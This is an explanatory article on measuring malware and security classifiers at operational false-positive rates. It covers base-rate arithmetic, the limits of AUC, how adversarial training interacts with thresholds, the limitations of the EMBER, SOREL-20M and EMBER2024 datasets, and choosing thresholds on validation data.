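# Measuring robust security classifiers at operational false-positive rates

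## Why security detectors must almost never raise a false alarm

A malware detector is a program that decides whether a file is malicious or harmless ("benign"). Antivirus products run detectors on personal computers, mail services run similar programs on incoming messages, and companies run others on their network traffic. Antivirus vendors long relied mostly on signatures, which are patterns that match known malware. Each signature matches only the malware it was written for and can take an analyst a lot of work, as Raff and Nicholas explain in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020). Researchers have therefore tried since the 1990s to train classifiers on labelled examples, hoping the classifiers will also recognise new malware.

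People who write malware alter it to get past detectors, and a detector is robust to the extent that it still flags the altered files. Almost all the files it scans are harmless, so even a small error rate on those files is enough to overwhelm its users with false alarms. A defence can make the detector better at catching altered malware while increasing false alarms, and some common ways of reporting results don't show that increase.

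### From score to verdict

A trained detector gives each file a score, for instance a number between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the file resembles the malware in the training data. The detector flags every file that scores above a threshold and lets the rest through. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign files that the detector wrongly flags. The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate (TPR) or recall, is the share of malicious files that it flags. Raising the threshold can lower either rate but never increase it. Anyone can therefore make the FPR as low as they like if they are willing to miss enough malware.

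Plotting the detection rate against the FPR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) points out that every detector's curve runs from the point where it flags nothing and both rates are 0 to the point where it flags everything and both rates are 1. Changing the threshold moves a detector along its curve, but only a better detector has a curve that rises more steeply from the lower-left corner.

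Researchers often summarise the curve with a single number, the area under it (AUC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. This is a fair measure for someone with a backlog of files, since it rewards a detector for ranking malware first. Raff and Nicholas recommend it for that purpose, and they cite an estimate that an expert can need around ten hours to characterise one malicious program, so the order of the files matters. AUC is seriously flawed as a measure of an antivirus product because the part of the plot with an FPR below 0.1% is only one thousandth of its width. A detector that catches nothing there can still have an AUC of 0.999.

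The effect shows up in real detectors. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, compared two models on SOREL-20M, a collection of 20 million Windows program files from the security company Sophos. One was LightGBM, a method that adds up many small decision trees, and the other a neural network. Both read the same features, and in both cases the score was an average over five copies of the model. Their AUCs were 98.4% and 99.8%, which looks like a small difference. The detection rates were these:

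| Target FPR | LightGBM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80.6% | 97.8% |
| 0.1% | 52.6% | 94.4% |
| 0.01% | 23.0% | 90.2% |
| 0.001% | 9.9% | 80.2% |

At the strictest setting, the neural network detects eight times as much malware. Each row gives the detection rate when the threshold is set to produce a chosen FPR, and the left-hand column lists that target FPR. The realised FPR on new files can differ from the target, especially if the threshold was set on the wrong data or the files have changed since training.

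*Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020) describes adjusting the threshold to meet a target false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, as the normal way to build these models. It also reports that this didn't help with one production detector for malicious macros in Microsoft Office documents, which kept flagging the same 58 harmless files through several rebuilds. These files scored so high that a threshold above them would have passed almost every file as benign, including malware.

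### The arithmetic of rare malware

Suppose a detector examines one million files, of which 100 are malicious, and catches 95 of them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms are real. At 0.1%, it raises about 1,000 false alarms for the same 95 detections. At 0.001%, it raises only about 10, so most of the alarms are real.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that 1 in 10,000 files is malicious. Nguyen and colleagues cite a much higher share, one malicious file for every 80 benign ones on a network. At that rate, one million files would include about 12,346 malicious ones, and the same detector would catch about 11,728 of them.

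| FPR | False alarms, 1 file in 10,000 malicious | Share of alarms that are real | False alarms, 80 benign files to 1 malicious | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% | 9,877 | 54% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% | 988 | 92% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% | 99 | 99% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% | 10 | 99.9% |

Write p for the share of files that are malicious, D for the detection rate and F for the FPR. The share of alarms that are real, which statisticians call precision, is then

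pD / (pD + (1 − p)F).

Half of all alarms are real when F equals D × p / (1 − p), which is about 0.0095% in the first case and 1.2% in the second. As a rule of thumb, then, the FPR must be no larger than the share of malware in the stream for at least half of the alarms to be real. At the ratio of 80 to 1, an FPR of 0.1% seems low enough for an analyst who only wants most alarms to be worth opening. But at that FPR, the detector blocks nearly as many people's harmless files as in the first case, because almost all the files are benign in both cases.

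Two popular measures, accuracy and the F1 score, hide this. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. In the first stream, a detector that flags nothing is 99.99% accurate, while the one with a 95% detection rate and a 1% FPR is only 99.0% accurate. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, and it depends on the mix of files in the test. The detector with the 95% detection rate has an F1 of 0.97 on a test set with equal numbers of malicious and benign files, but at the same threshold its F1 is 0.02 on the stream with 1 malicious file in 10,000.

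The argument comes from intrusion detection, the monitoring of computers and networks for break-ins. In the longer, 2000 version of *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen workstations and servers. It writes one million log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records, so only 1 record in 50,000 comes from an attack. If a detector catches every attack record and raises a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 harmless ones, about 66% of its alarms are real. If it raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Detection rate matters much less. At the lower false-alarm rate, 58% of alarms are still real when the detector catches only 70% of attack records. Axelsson therefore called the false-alarm rate the limiting factor. The base-rate fallacy is the human tendency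 to ignore how rare something is when judging the evidence for it.

Axelsson had no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, so he used studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most people would lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms were false.

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign files that a detector flags, but practitioners often use the term for the share of alarms that are false. Nguyen and colleagues cite a survey in which incident-response teams reported false-positive rates above 50%. Those must be shares of alarms, since nobody would keep a detector that flagged half of all benign files. In the example above, the detector has an FPR of 0.1%, yet 91% of its alarms are false.

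### What practitioners accept, and what a false alarm costs

There is no agreed limit. Raff and Nicholas found that where researchers take false alarms seriously, most of the work achieves an FPR between 0.1% and 1%. Nguyen and colleagues say production systems need an FPR of at most 0.1%, and preferably 0.001% or less. They list papers with figures from 0.1% down to 0.00002%. *RS-Del* (2023), a paper on provable robustness, says that vendors typically tune detectors to less than 0.1–1%, and sets most of its own models to 0.5% to compare them. A shared rate is sensible for a comparison, but 0.5% is 500 times the highest rate that Nguyen and colleagues would prefer in production.

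Commercial tests of file scanners are stricter than much of the research. The testing company Virus Bulletin (2025) states in its plan for the 2026 tests that its VB100 certification checks whether a product detects common Windows threats without an excessive number of false alarms. Virus Bulletin's *VB100 for vendors* sets a much looser limit on missed threats than on false alarms: a product must flag at least 75% of the malicious files and at most 0.05% of the clean ones. Under an earlier version of Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Methodology*, each test used about 100,000 clean files, so 0.05% would be 50 files. Good products do far better than this limit. Raff and Nicholas cite a test in which antivirus products raised fewer than 20 false alarms on more than a million files, or under 0.002%, though the testers did not publish the exact mix of files.

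AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026), from another testing company, ran 20 consumer products against 10,000 malware samples in March 2026. The products stopped between 99.09% and 99.98% of the samples and raised between 2 and 54 false alarms. F-Secure and TotalAV stopped the most samples (9,998 each), but AV-Comparatives lowered their awards because each raised 19 false alarms. Kaspersky stopped 9,997 with 2 false alarms and received the top award. AV-Comparatives tolerates up to ten false alarms, because a product with lax rules can easily reach a high detection rate. It does not give the size of its clean set, so the counts can be used to rank the products but not to calculate their FPRs. Panda had the most false alarms and the second-lowest protection rate, which shows that products differ in their ROC curves as well as in their operating points.

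A file scanner's false alarms harm people who are just trying to run a program. According to AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026), a single customer report can create a great deal of engineering and support work, and some cases end in lost data or a system that will not run. Raff and Nicholas warn that users stop using a product they have to overrule too often, and then its detection rate no longer matters. The scanner also gives the same verdict wherever the same file appears, so one bad rule can flag a popular program on a very large number of machines. Vendors can keep lists of known good files, but these have limited coverage. A study of 100 million machines, cited by Raff and Nicholas, found that 94% of the applications were unique to one machine.

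Mail filters work at false-positive rates far below those usual in malware research. Microsoft's *Built-in security features for all cloud mailboxes* lists service commitments to catch more than 99% of spam and to keep false positives below 1 in 250,000, or 0.0004%. Campus Technology's *Email Security Transparency Dashboard Added to Office 365 Defender* (2025) gives Microsoft's measured averages as 0.001% of clean messages wrongly blocked and 0.003% of malicious ones missed. For false virus detections, Broadcom's *Performance Against Service Level Targets* sets a ceiling of 0.0001% and reports monthly values of around 0.000004%. Google's figure for spam was higher, with Gmail sending less than 0.05% of wanted mail to the spam folder (Van Allen, 2015). I would treat all of these figures only as orders of magnitude, because the companies measured them themselves and a rate over all mail is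 lower than a rate over clean mail alone.

The volume of mail explains much of this strictness. Someone who receives 50 wanted messages a day would lose one every 40 days at a false-positive rate of 0.05%, and one about every 14 years at 1 in 250,000. False alarms also do more harm when the flagged message is hard to recover. Spam in a junk folder is easy to retrieve. Microsoft puts messages with malware into a quarantine that only administrators can open by default, and a recipient who never learns of a message cannot look for it.

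In a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks, an alarm usually doesn't block anything. It joins a queue that analysts have to read, so their working time limits how many alarms they can handle. To take an invented but plausible example, nine analysts who can each check 50 alarms a day can check 450 in total. If the detector examines ten million harmless events a day, an FPR of 0.0045% would fill all of their time with false alarms and leave none for real ones. Yang, Chen and colleagues studied four years of network alerts at a supercomputing centre with a nine-person team in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. The system raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and in the later years software handled some of them automatically. Only 0.01% of the alerts were related to successful attacks.

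Most of the remaining alerts were not mistakes in the narrow sense. At least 27% came from failed attacks, and 49% were "benign triggers", where the rule correctly matched an event that had a legitimate explanation. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports the same distinction from 21 practitioners in seven centres. This distinction may explain why security staff in a 2019 study said that false positives were not a major problem for them. A more accurate classifier would do little about benign triggers, because the rule already matches what it was written to match. More specific rules might help, since *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) cites research that attributes a great deal of unnecessary work to unspecific ones.

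False alarms make analysts' work tedious, then burn them out, and eventually lead them to stop believing the alarms. Alahmadi and colleagues recall the 2013 break-in at the American retailer Target. A new $1.6 million detection tool flagged the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the file automatically, but staff had switched that function off. According to the same study, most centres avoid such automatic responses because false alarms have made them unwilling to trust the tools with anything that could interrupt the business.

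### What an attack does to these numbers

Evasion means altering a malicious file so that its score drops below the threshold but the program still does harm. Researchers simulate it in two ways. A feature-space attack changes the model's input numbers, and the result may not correspond to any real program. A problem-space attack changes the program itself and keeps it working, which is harder. A small change to any pixel leaves a picture intact, as Raff and Nicholas note, but changing an arbitrary byte can break a program. Some attackers therefore only add a section that the program never uses.

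The most direct defence is adversarial training, which means altering malware so that it evades the detector, then adding it to the training data so that the detector learns to flag it. Papers usually report the benefit as a drop in the attack success rate, the share of attacked malicious files that score below the threshold. This rate usually counts only files that the detector flagged before the attack, because it already missed the others.

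The attack success rate depends on the threshold. If a file scores s and the threshold is t, the attacker has to remove s − t. Suppose four malicious files score 0.99, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.65, and an attack can take 0.10 off any score. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags all four files both before and after the attack, so attack success is zero. If we raise the threshold to 0.9 to get rid of false alarms, the detector flags only the top two. The attack lowers their scores to 0.89 and 0.85, so attack success is 100%. The model and the attack are the same in both cases, but the higher threshold leaves the attacker less score to remove.

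Attack success does not always rise with the threshold. Suppose 90 malicious files score 0.55, 10 score 0.99, and the attack lowers each score by 0.10. At a threshold of 0.5, the attack succeeds on 90% of the files. At 0.8, the detector misses the 90 lower-scoring files even without an attack, so they no longer count towards attack success, and it still catches the other ten, which score 0.89 after the attack. Attack success falls to zero, although the detector flags the same number of altered files as before and now also misses 90% of the unaltered malware.

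The detection rate under attack, the share of all malicious files that the detector still flags after the attacker has altered them, avoids this problem. For a given set of altered files it can never go up when the threshold does. It also follows from two numbers that many papers report. Call the detection rate on unaltered malware the clean detection rate, D, and the attack success rate A. Out of N malicious files the detector flags D × N before the attack. The attacker gets A × D × N of those through, which leaves D × N × (1 − A). Dividing by N gives

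detection rate under attack = D × (1 − A).

The formula holds if D and A come from the same files at the same threshold, if A counts only files that the detector flagged before the attack, and if files it missed before the attack stay missed. The last condition can fail because a clumsy alteration may make a file look more suspicious. If a share B of the missed files rises above the threshold, the detection rate under attack increases by (1 − D) × B. Files that the attacker tried and failed to alter have to count as failed attacks, since leaving them out would make A too high. If a paper calculates A over all malicious files, including those the detector had already missed, the detection rate under attack is 1 − A, and multiplying by D would count those misses twice.

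A defence can lower the attack success rate, the usual measure, and still make a detector worse. In an invented example, an undefended detector and an adversarially trained one each scan 1,000 malicious files at an FPR of 0.1%. The undefended detector has a clean detection rate of 90%, so it flags 900 files before the attack. The attack succeeds on 40% of those, leaving 540 flagged. Adversarial training halves the attack success rate to 20%, but it also raises the scores of files that look mostly harmless, including some benign programs, so the threshold has to go up to keep the FPR at 0.1%. This lowers the clean detection rate to 60%, and the defended detector flags 600 files before the attack and 480 after it.

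It does worse even when the attacker alters every file, and much worse when the attacker alters none, so it would do worse on any mixture of altered and unaltered malware. To break even when every file is altered, it would need to detect 67.5% of unaltered malware (54% divided by 0.8).

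## What EMBER, SOREL-20M and EMBER2024 can and cannot measure

A defended classifier can match an undefended one at an FPR of 1% and still do worse at 0.1%, and only a test with many benign files will show the difference. Few research groups can collect that many files, so much research on Windows malware relies on three public datasets. The security company Endgame released EMBER in 2018 and later added a harder version built from 2018 files. Sophos released SOREL-20M in 2020. A group that included both of EMBER's original creators released EMBER2024 in 2025.

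### Size, dates and features

All three collections describe a program by numbers computed from its file without running it. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) uses eight groups of these features. Five come from parsing the file: its header, its sections, the functions it imports, the functions it exports, and general properties such as its size. The other three are a count of each byte value, a similar count that also reflects how random the surrounding data look, and statistics about readable text. The EMBER code converts the eight groups into 2,351 numbers. SOREL-20M uses the second version of these features, and EMBER2024 uses a third version with 2,568 numbers.

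| | EMBER 2017 | EMBER 2018 | SOREL-20M | EMBER2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 1.1 million | 1 million | 19.7 million | 3.2 million |
| Period | up to December 2017 | up to 2018 | January 2017 to April 2019 | September 2023 to December 2024 |
| Labelled training files | 600,000 | 600,000 | 12.7 million | 2.6 million |
| Malicious test files | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,360,622 | 303,000 |
| Benign test files | 100,000 | 100,000 | 2,834,441 | 303,000 |
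| False alarms at an FPR of 0.1% | 100 | 100 | 2,834 | 303 |
| False alarms at an FPR of 0.001% | 1 | 1 | 28 | 3 |

In every collection, the test files appeared later than the training files, as they would for a detector in use. The EMBER 2017 test files are from November and December. *SOREL-20M* (Harang and Rudd, 2020) suggests training on files seen before 29 November 2018 and testing on those seen from 12 January 2019. The 2.5 million files from the six weeks in between form a validation set, which researchers can use to set the threshold. The EMBER editions have no validation set, so researchers have to hold one out from the training data.

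Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) built *EMBER2024* from 50,500 files from each of 64 weeks, with the first 52 weeks for training and the last 12 for testing. About nine in ten files are Windows programs, and the rest are Android apps, Linux programs and PDF documents. Each week has equal numbers of malicious and benign files of each type. They skipped any file that closely resembled one already chosen from the same week, so that a burst of near-identical malware cannot dominate the test.

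About 60% of SOREL-20M's training files are malicious, but only 32% of its test files are. A shift in class balance changes precision and the F1 score, but not the detection rate or the FPR.

The figures in the last two rows of the table limit what each collection can measure. Nguyen and colleagues advise against trusting a detection rate if the size of the test set times the FPR is below 100. Chance alone moves a count of n false alarms by roughly the square root of n, which is 10% of the count when n is 100, 19% when it is 28 and 58% when it is 3. If we apply the rule to benign files, EMBER can measure down to an FPR of 0.1%, EMBER2024 to about 0.03%, and SOREL-20M to about 0.0035%. None of them reaches the 0.001% that Nguyen and colleagues want in production, and their SOREL-20M results at that rate don't meet their rule.

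The limit is tighter for a single file type. EMBER2024's test set has 180,000 benign 32-bit Windows programs but only 6,000 benign PDF files and 3,000 benign Linux programs, so an FPR of 0.1% on Linux means three false alarms.

### The 92.9% figure and the other baselines

Each collection came with at least one trained baseline model. Later papers often say that EMBER's detects 92.9% of malware at an FPR of 0.1%, which is the published figure rounded down. Anderson and Roth report a detection rate above 92.99% at an FPR below 0.1%, and above 98.2% at an FPR below 1%. The model was LightGBM with default settings, and the threshold was a score of 0.871. They also trained MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, on the programs behind the dataset. It detected 92.2% and 97.3% of malware at the same two FPRs.

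Anderson and Roth read the 92.99% off the test set's ROC curve, so achieving it on new files requires already knowing the right threshold. The figure also applies only to the 2017 files, as *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) notes. Elastic, which took over Endgame and now maintains the data, warns that the 2017 and 2018 editions used different selection criteria and that the 2018 files were deliberately chosen to be harder to classify. According to Endgame's *EMBER Improvements* (2019), the 2018 selection also removed the worst outliers and many duplicates.

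Brown, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2023), in *Automated Machine Learning for Deep Learning based Malware Detection*, give indirect evidence of the baseline's detection rate on EMBER 2018. They cite another team that detected 90.0% at an FPR of 0.1% and describe this as 3.2% better than the baseline. The baseline therefore detected about 87%, whether the 3.2% means percentage points or a relative gain. A paper that tests on EMBER 2018 and compares itself with 92.99% is using a baseline figure about six points too high.

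Brown and colleagues' results show how much the choice of dataset matters. They used software to search for a good neural network design on EMBER 2018 and again on SOREL-20M, then trained the EMBER 2018 design from scratch on the 2017 files.

| Test data | Detection rate at 1% FPR | Detection rate at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| EMBER 2017 | 99.7% | 95.6% |
| EMBER 2018 | 96.9% | 41.7% |
| SOREL-20M | 99.3% | 96.5% |

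At an FPR of 1%, the three results are within three percentage points of each other. At 0.1%, the same design's detection rate on the 2018 malware is less than half its rate on the 2017 malware. The EMBER 2018 result at 0.1% is also sensitive to how the final version of the network is chosen. When Brown and colleagues chose it by training loss instead of F1 score, the detection rate fell from 41.7% to 18.8% at 0.1%, but only from 96.9% to 95.1% at 1%.

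With 100,000 benign test files, an FPR of 0.1% puts the threshold at about the score of the hundredth most suspicious benign file, and the detection rate is the share of malware that scores higher. If a network scores a hundred harmless programs slightly too high, the detection rate can fall sharply, even if the other 99,900 scores stay low. A good result is still possible on this dataset, since the team with 90.0% used the same files.

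Harang and Rudd published their SOREL-20M baselines as ROC curves without listing detection rates. The published rates come from others, such as those by Nguyen and colleagues in the previous section. Joyce and colleagues quote an AUC of 0.998 for the LightGBM model, but Nguyen and colleagues measured 0.984 for it and got 0.998 only for the neural network. The figure that Joyce and colleagues quote may therefore be the neural network's.

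EMBER2024's baseline is again a LightGBM model, with the same settings as SOREL-20M's. It detects 94.48% of the malware at an FPR of 1%. It misses about 5.5%, roughly three times the share that EMBER's baseline missed in 2017, though the newer test covers more file types. Joyce and colleagues write that many uses need an FPR below 0.1%, but they show detection at those rates only as a plotted curve. None of the original papers gives a numerical detection rate at an FPR below 0.1%.

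### What the labels leave out

Nobody can examine millions of files by hand, so the labels come mostly from antivirus products. VirusTotal scans each uploaded file with about 70 of these products and lists their verdicts. For EMBER 2017, Anderson and Roth labelled a file benign if no product flagged it and malicious if more than 40 did. The dataset has no labelled files in between, which is why they called it relatively "easy".

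EMBER2024 has a lower threshold for a malicious label, requiring detections from at least five products with no known relationship, such as one licensing its scanning engine from another. A benign file must have no detections in a scan at least 30 days after its first appearance. Joyce and colleagues discarded files that met neither condition. Sophos combined external and internal sources into one label instead of counting votes, according to Sophos AI's *Sophos-ReversingLabs (SOREL) 20 Million sample malware dataset* (2020).

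Discarding the uncertain files makes a test easier because the same files tend to be hard for both antivirus products and a trained detector. A harmless installer that looks enough like malware for three products to flag it will probably also get a high score from a model trained on those products' verdicts. A detector on someone's computer still has to classify that installer.

The effect on the FPR can be large. Suppose 200 of 10,000 harmless programs have a few mistaken antivirus detections, and the detector being tested wrongly flags 5% of those 200 and 0.05% of the others. A test without the 200 would measure an FPR of 0.05%. In use, the detector would flag ten of the 200 and about five of the remaining 9,800, so the true FPR would be about 0.15%. These numbers are invented, but the test will underestimate the FPR whenever the detector wrongly flags the discarded benign files more often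 than the others. EMBER and EMBER2024 measure the FPR only on harmless programs that no antivirus product currently flags.

The filter also inflates the detection rate, because it keeps the malware that many products recognise. The EMBER 2018 classifier flagged only 42.1% and 73.4% of the files in two other malware collections that Košťál and Jureček used, although differences in age and source may explain some of the shortfall.

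Wrong labels can also make a detector look worse than it is. A malicious file that every product misses is labeled benign, so a detector that catches it gets a false positive. This hardly matters at an FPR of 1%. But if 100 of EMBER's 100,000 benign test files were really malware, a perfect detector would have a measured FPR of 0.1%. Joyce and colleagues' waiting period gives vendors time to detect malware they first missed, which should remove many of these errors.

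Equal class sizes raise the share of alarms that are real. At an FPR of 1%, EMBER2024's baseline raises 3,030 false alarms on the test set and flags about 286,000 malicious files, so 99% of its alarms are real. With the same detection rate and FPR but 80 benign files for every malicious one, only about 54% would be real. Balanced classes are still useful for training and give precise estimates of both rates.

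### The malware that every product missed

CrowdStrike's *EMBER2024* (2025), a post from the employer of one of the authors, says the original EMBER was too easy. Its baseline had an AUC of 0.99911, which left almost no room to measure improvement. EMBER2024 therefore includes a separate "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files. No product on VirusTotal detected any of them at first, but at least 30 days later enough products did to label them malicious.

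The challenge set has no benign files, so Joyce and colleagues combined it with the 303,000 benign files from the ordinary test set. They reported the usual AUC (ROC AUC) and precision-recall AUC (PR AUC). PR AUC is the area under the curve of precision against detection rate, so it is roughly the average share of alarms that are real as the threshold falls and the detector catches more malware.

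| Malicious files in the test | Benign files per malicious file | ROC AUC | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set (303,000) | 1 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| New families (2,709) | 112 | not given | 0.899 |
| Challenge set (6,315) | 48 | 0.954 | 0.572 |

The decline in ROC AUC to 0.954 is larger than it looks, because the detector now ranks 4.6% of all pairs of a malicious and a benign file in the wrong order instead of 0.3%, about 15 times as many. On average, some 13,900 benign files score higher than a challenge file, but an FPR of 0.1% allows only 303 benign files above the threshold. ROC AUC stays high because the great majority of benign files score very low, below even evasive malware. The ratio of the classes has no effect on this measure, although Joyce and colleagues attribute the high ROC AUC to the unequal classes.

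PR AUC depends on the ratio of malicious to benign files. At the threshold that gives an FPR of 1%, the detector raises 3,030 false alarms whichever malware is in the test. With 303,000 ordinary malicious files, 99% of the alarms are real. With only 6,315 files that were equally easy to detect, the detector would catch 5,966 of them and 66% of the alarms would be real. A detector that scored files at random would have a PR AUC of about 0.5 in the ordinary test and 0.02 in the challenge test. So some of the fall in PR AUC from 0.997 to 0.572 would have happened even if the challenge files were no harder to detect than the ordinary ones.

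The result on new families helps to separate the two causes. Malware analysts group related programs into families. The test set contains 2,709 files from 75 families that have at least ten files each and do not occur in the training set. The PR AUC for these files was 0.899, even though the ratio was much more lopsided than for the challenge files, at 112 benign files to one malicious file. For a given ROC curve, a milder ratio can only raise precision. If the challenge files were as easy to rank as the new families, they would therefore have scored above 0.899. The remaining gap of at least 0.33, which is most of the decline, must come from the files themselves.

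Whether new families are hard to detect is less clear. Joyce and colleagues conclude that performance clearly degrades on them, but they compare a PR AUC measured with 112 benign files per malicious file to one measured with equal numbers. At the threshold that gives a 1% FPR, ordinary malware at 112 to 1 would give a precision of only 46%, so the ratio might explain much of the drop to 0.899, and conceivably all of it. Testing 2,709 randomly chosen files from known families against the same benign files would settle this, as would comparing the two groups' detection rates at an FPR of 0.1%, which don't depend on the ratio.

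Results for single file types show the same problem. On their respective challenge files, the PDF model has a lower ROC AUC than the model for 32-bit Windows programs (0.907 against 0.969) but a higher PR AUC (0.784 against 0.665). The PDF test has about 7 benign files per malicious file, and the Windows test has about 56.

On Android apps, ROC AUC and PR AUC rank two models in opposite order even when the test files are identical. A model trained only on Android apps has a ROC AUC of 0.910 and a PR AUC of 0.237, while the model trained on all file types has 0.870 and 0.764. If these figures are right, the specialised model ranks malware better on average but gives some harmless apps its highest scores. It would be the worse choice at a strict threshold, but someone comparing only ROC AUC would choose it.

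The challenge set measures how well a detector handles malware that got past other products. Nobody altered these files to evade the LightGBM baseline in particular, so the results measure clean detection on difficult files, not detection under attack. The set also draws on all 64 weeks, so many of its files are as old as the training data. It omits files that only one to four products ever detected, because those files never qualified as malicious.

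### Features without files, and malware without benign files

Measuring detection under attack requires altering malware and scoring it again, which none of the three collections makes easy. Anderson and Roth released EMBER as features and hashes, which identify a file without containing it. Copyright often protects benign programs, and VirusTotal doesn't allow its customers to pass files on. EMBER2024 has the same restriction. Its dataset card, *EMBER2024 Dataset*, describes a later supplement with the raw bytes of 16.4 million functions, but these are fragments of programs and all come from malicious files.

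When only a list of features is available, the natural way to test a defence is a feature-space attack, which edits the list directly and may produce one that matches no real program. Adding a block of text to the end of a real file changes its size, byte counts and text statistics together, whereas an attack on the list can change the text statistics alone. The list also can't be converted back into a program. EMBER reduces the names of all imported functions to 1,024 numbers, so different functions share a number. A feature-space test may therefore credit a defence for stopping attacks that no malware author could carry out, or penalise it for failing to stop them.

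Someone with enough money can get around this by using the hashes to download the files from VirusTotal. Nguyen and colleagues give the total size of the programs behind EMBER 2018 as 1.1 terabytes, and Anderson and Roth say that downloading on that scale requires a paid subscription. Joyce and colleagues published code that fetches the EMBER2024 files for users with access to VirusTotal.

SOREL-20M includes programs, but only malicious ones. Sophos released 9.9 million of them, "disarmed" by setting two header fields to zero so that Windows won't run them. Harang and Rudd left out the benign files because of possible intellectual-property claims. The malicious files are enough for one kind of problem-space experiment. A researcher can set the threshold with the benign feature lists, alter the malware, extract its features again and count how many files the detector still flags. Confirming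 that the altered malware still works would require undoing the disarming and running it.

Even this experiment can give misleading results. EMBER's features record the zeroed fields, so the researcher has to restore them before scoring a file. The features also depend on the version of the software that parses the file. Elastic warns that a model trained with one version gives unpredictable results with another, and a careless researcher could mistake those results for the effect of an attack.

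SOREL-20M cannot be used to measure the FPR of detectors that read raw bytes, because it does not include the bytes of any benign files. If benign programs are added from elsewhere, a network could learn to identify malware only by the two fields that are zeroed in SOREL-20M's malware files. Bommarito (2025) observes in *Binary-30K* that most studies use only SOREL-20M's features.

The alternative is to collect files privately. Sophos AI says this is why most published results on malware detection cannot be compared directly. Private collections are also usually small. *Burning the Adversarial Bridges* (2023) tested defences on real Windows programs with 2,817 benign test files and fixed the FPR at 1% and 3%. An FPR of 1% on that set is 28 false alarms, but 0.1% would be about three, which is too few to set a threshold, so the size of the test set more or less ruled out stricter rates.

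Some newer collections offer more, but they are much smaller than SOREL-20M. BODMAS (Yang, 2021) has features for 77,142 benign and 57,293 malicious Windows files, and offers disarmed malware on request. Bommarito's Binary-30K contains 29,793 whole programs, about 27% of them malicious. Its benign files come from Linux distributions and Windows itself.

Operating-system files are easy to obtain but a poor sample of what people download. Anderson and Roth tested a free Adobe classifier whose benign training files were mostly Windows' own programs. Other researchers had suspected that the classifier learned to tell Windows components from everything else. On EMBER's test files, it missed 8% of the malware and wrongly flagged 53% of the benign programs, though Anderson and Roth could not tell how much of this was due to the age of its training data.

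## Choosing the threshold on the test data

An antivirus company has to choose its threshold before its customers' files arrive, but Anderson and Roth took EMBER's 92.99% detection rate from the ROC curve of the test files, which means the threshold was set on the test data. Nguyen and colleagues found that in every earlier malware paper they knew of, the threshold either came from the test set or was not explained.

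### Setting the threshold in advance

The correct procedure needs three separate sets of files: one to train the detector, a validation set to choose the threshold, and a test set to measure the result.

1. Choose a target FPR, such as 0.1%, according to how many false alarms the users can tolerate.
2. Score the benign validation files and set the threshold so that 0.1% of them score above it.
3. Apply this threshold to the test files without adjusting it.
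4. Report the realised FPR together with the detection rate.

The training files can't be used in step 2. The detector gives unusually low scores to the benign files it was trained on, so a threshold set on them would be too low for new files. Nguyen and colleagues also left a margin in case the test files were harder. For a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, they set the threshold to give 0.09% on the validation files.

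In a robustness test, the same fixed threshold applies to the altered malware. A defence changes the scores, so the defended and undefended detectors each need their own threshold, set on the same validation files. Their realised FPRs can still differ. If the defended detector has a realised FPR of 0.15% and the undefended one 0.1%, some of the defended detector's extra detections come from its more lenient threshold.

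Nguyen and colleagues criticize papers that pick one point on a ROC curve computed on test data and present it as the performance a user would get. They do not object to computing the whole curve on test data, since drawing it doesn't require choosing a threshold.

### How far the detection rates were off

Nguyen and colleagues tested three kinds of model on EMBER2018, namely LightGBM, logistic regression, and MalConv, the network that reads raw bytes. The logistic regression computed a weighted sum over 94,225 eight-byte sequences that a file may or may not contain. On SOREL-20M, they used the five LightGBM models and five neural networks that Harang and Rudd had released.

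EMBER2018 has no validation set, so Nguyen and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation. They divided the training data into five parts, trained on four and scored the fifth, and repeated this until every file had a score from a model that had not been trained on it.

They then compared the detection rates read off the test curve with those from the validation threshold. The relative error exceeded 30% in the worst cases, or more than 15 percentage points for a detection rate of 50%. The error generally grew as the FPR fell. When they shrank only the validation set, the errors grew further and the strictest thresholds became impossible to set. With 10,000 benign validation files, for example, a single false alarm is already an FPR of 0.01%.

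The SOREL-20M detection rates given earlier came from validation thresholds, which produced these realised FPRs:

| Target FPR | LightGBM, realised FPR | LightGBM, detection rate | Neural network, realised FPR | Neural network, detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.175% | 80.6% | 0.866% | 97.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.149% | 52.6% | 0.097% | 94.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.0043% | 23.0% | 0.0089% | 90.2% |
| 0.001% | 0.00039% | 9.9% | 0.00042% | 80.2% |

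The neural network's false-positive rate stayed below the target every time. At a target of 0.1%, LightGBM raised 4,232 false alarms, more than the 2,834 allowed. At 0.01%, it raised 123, fewer than the 283 allowed.

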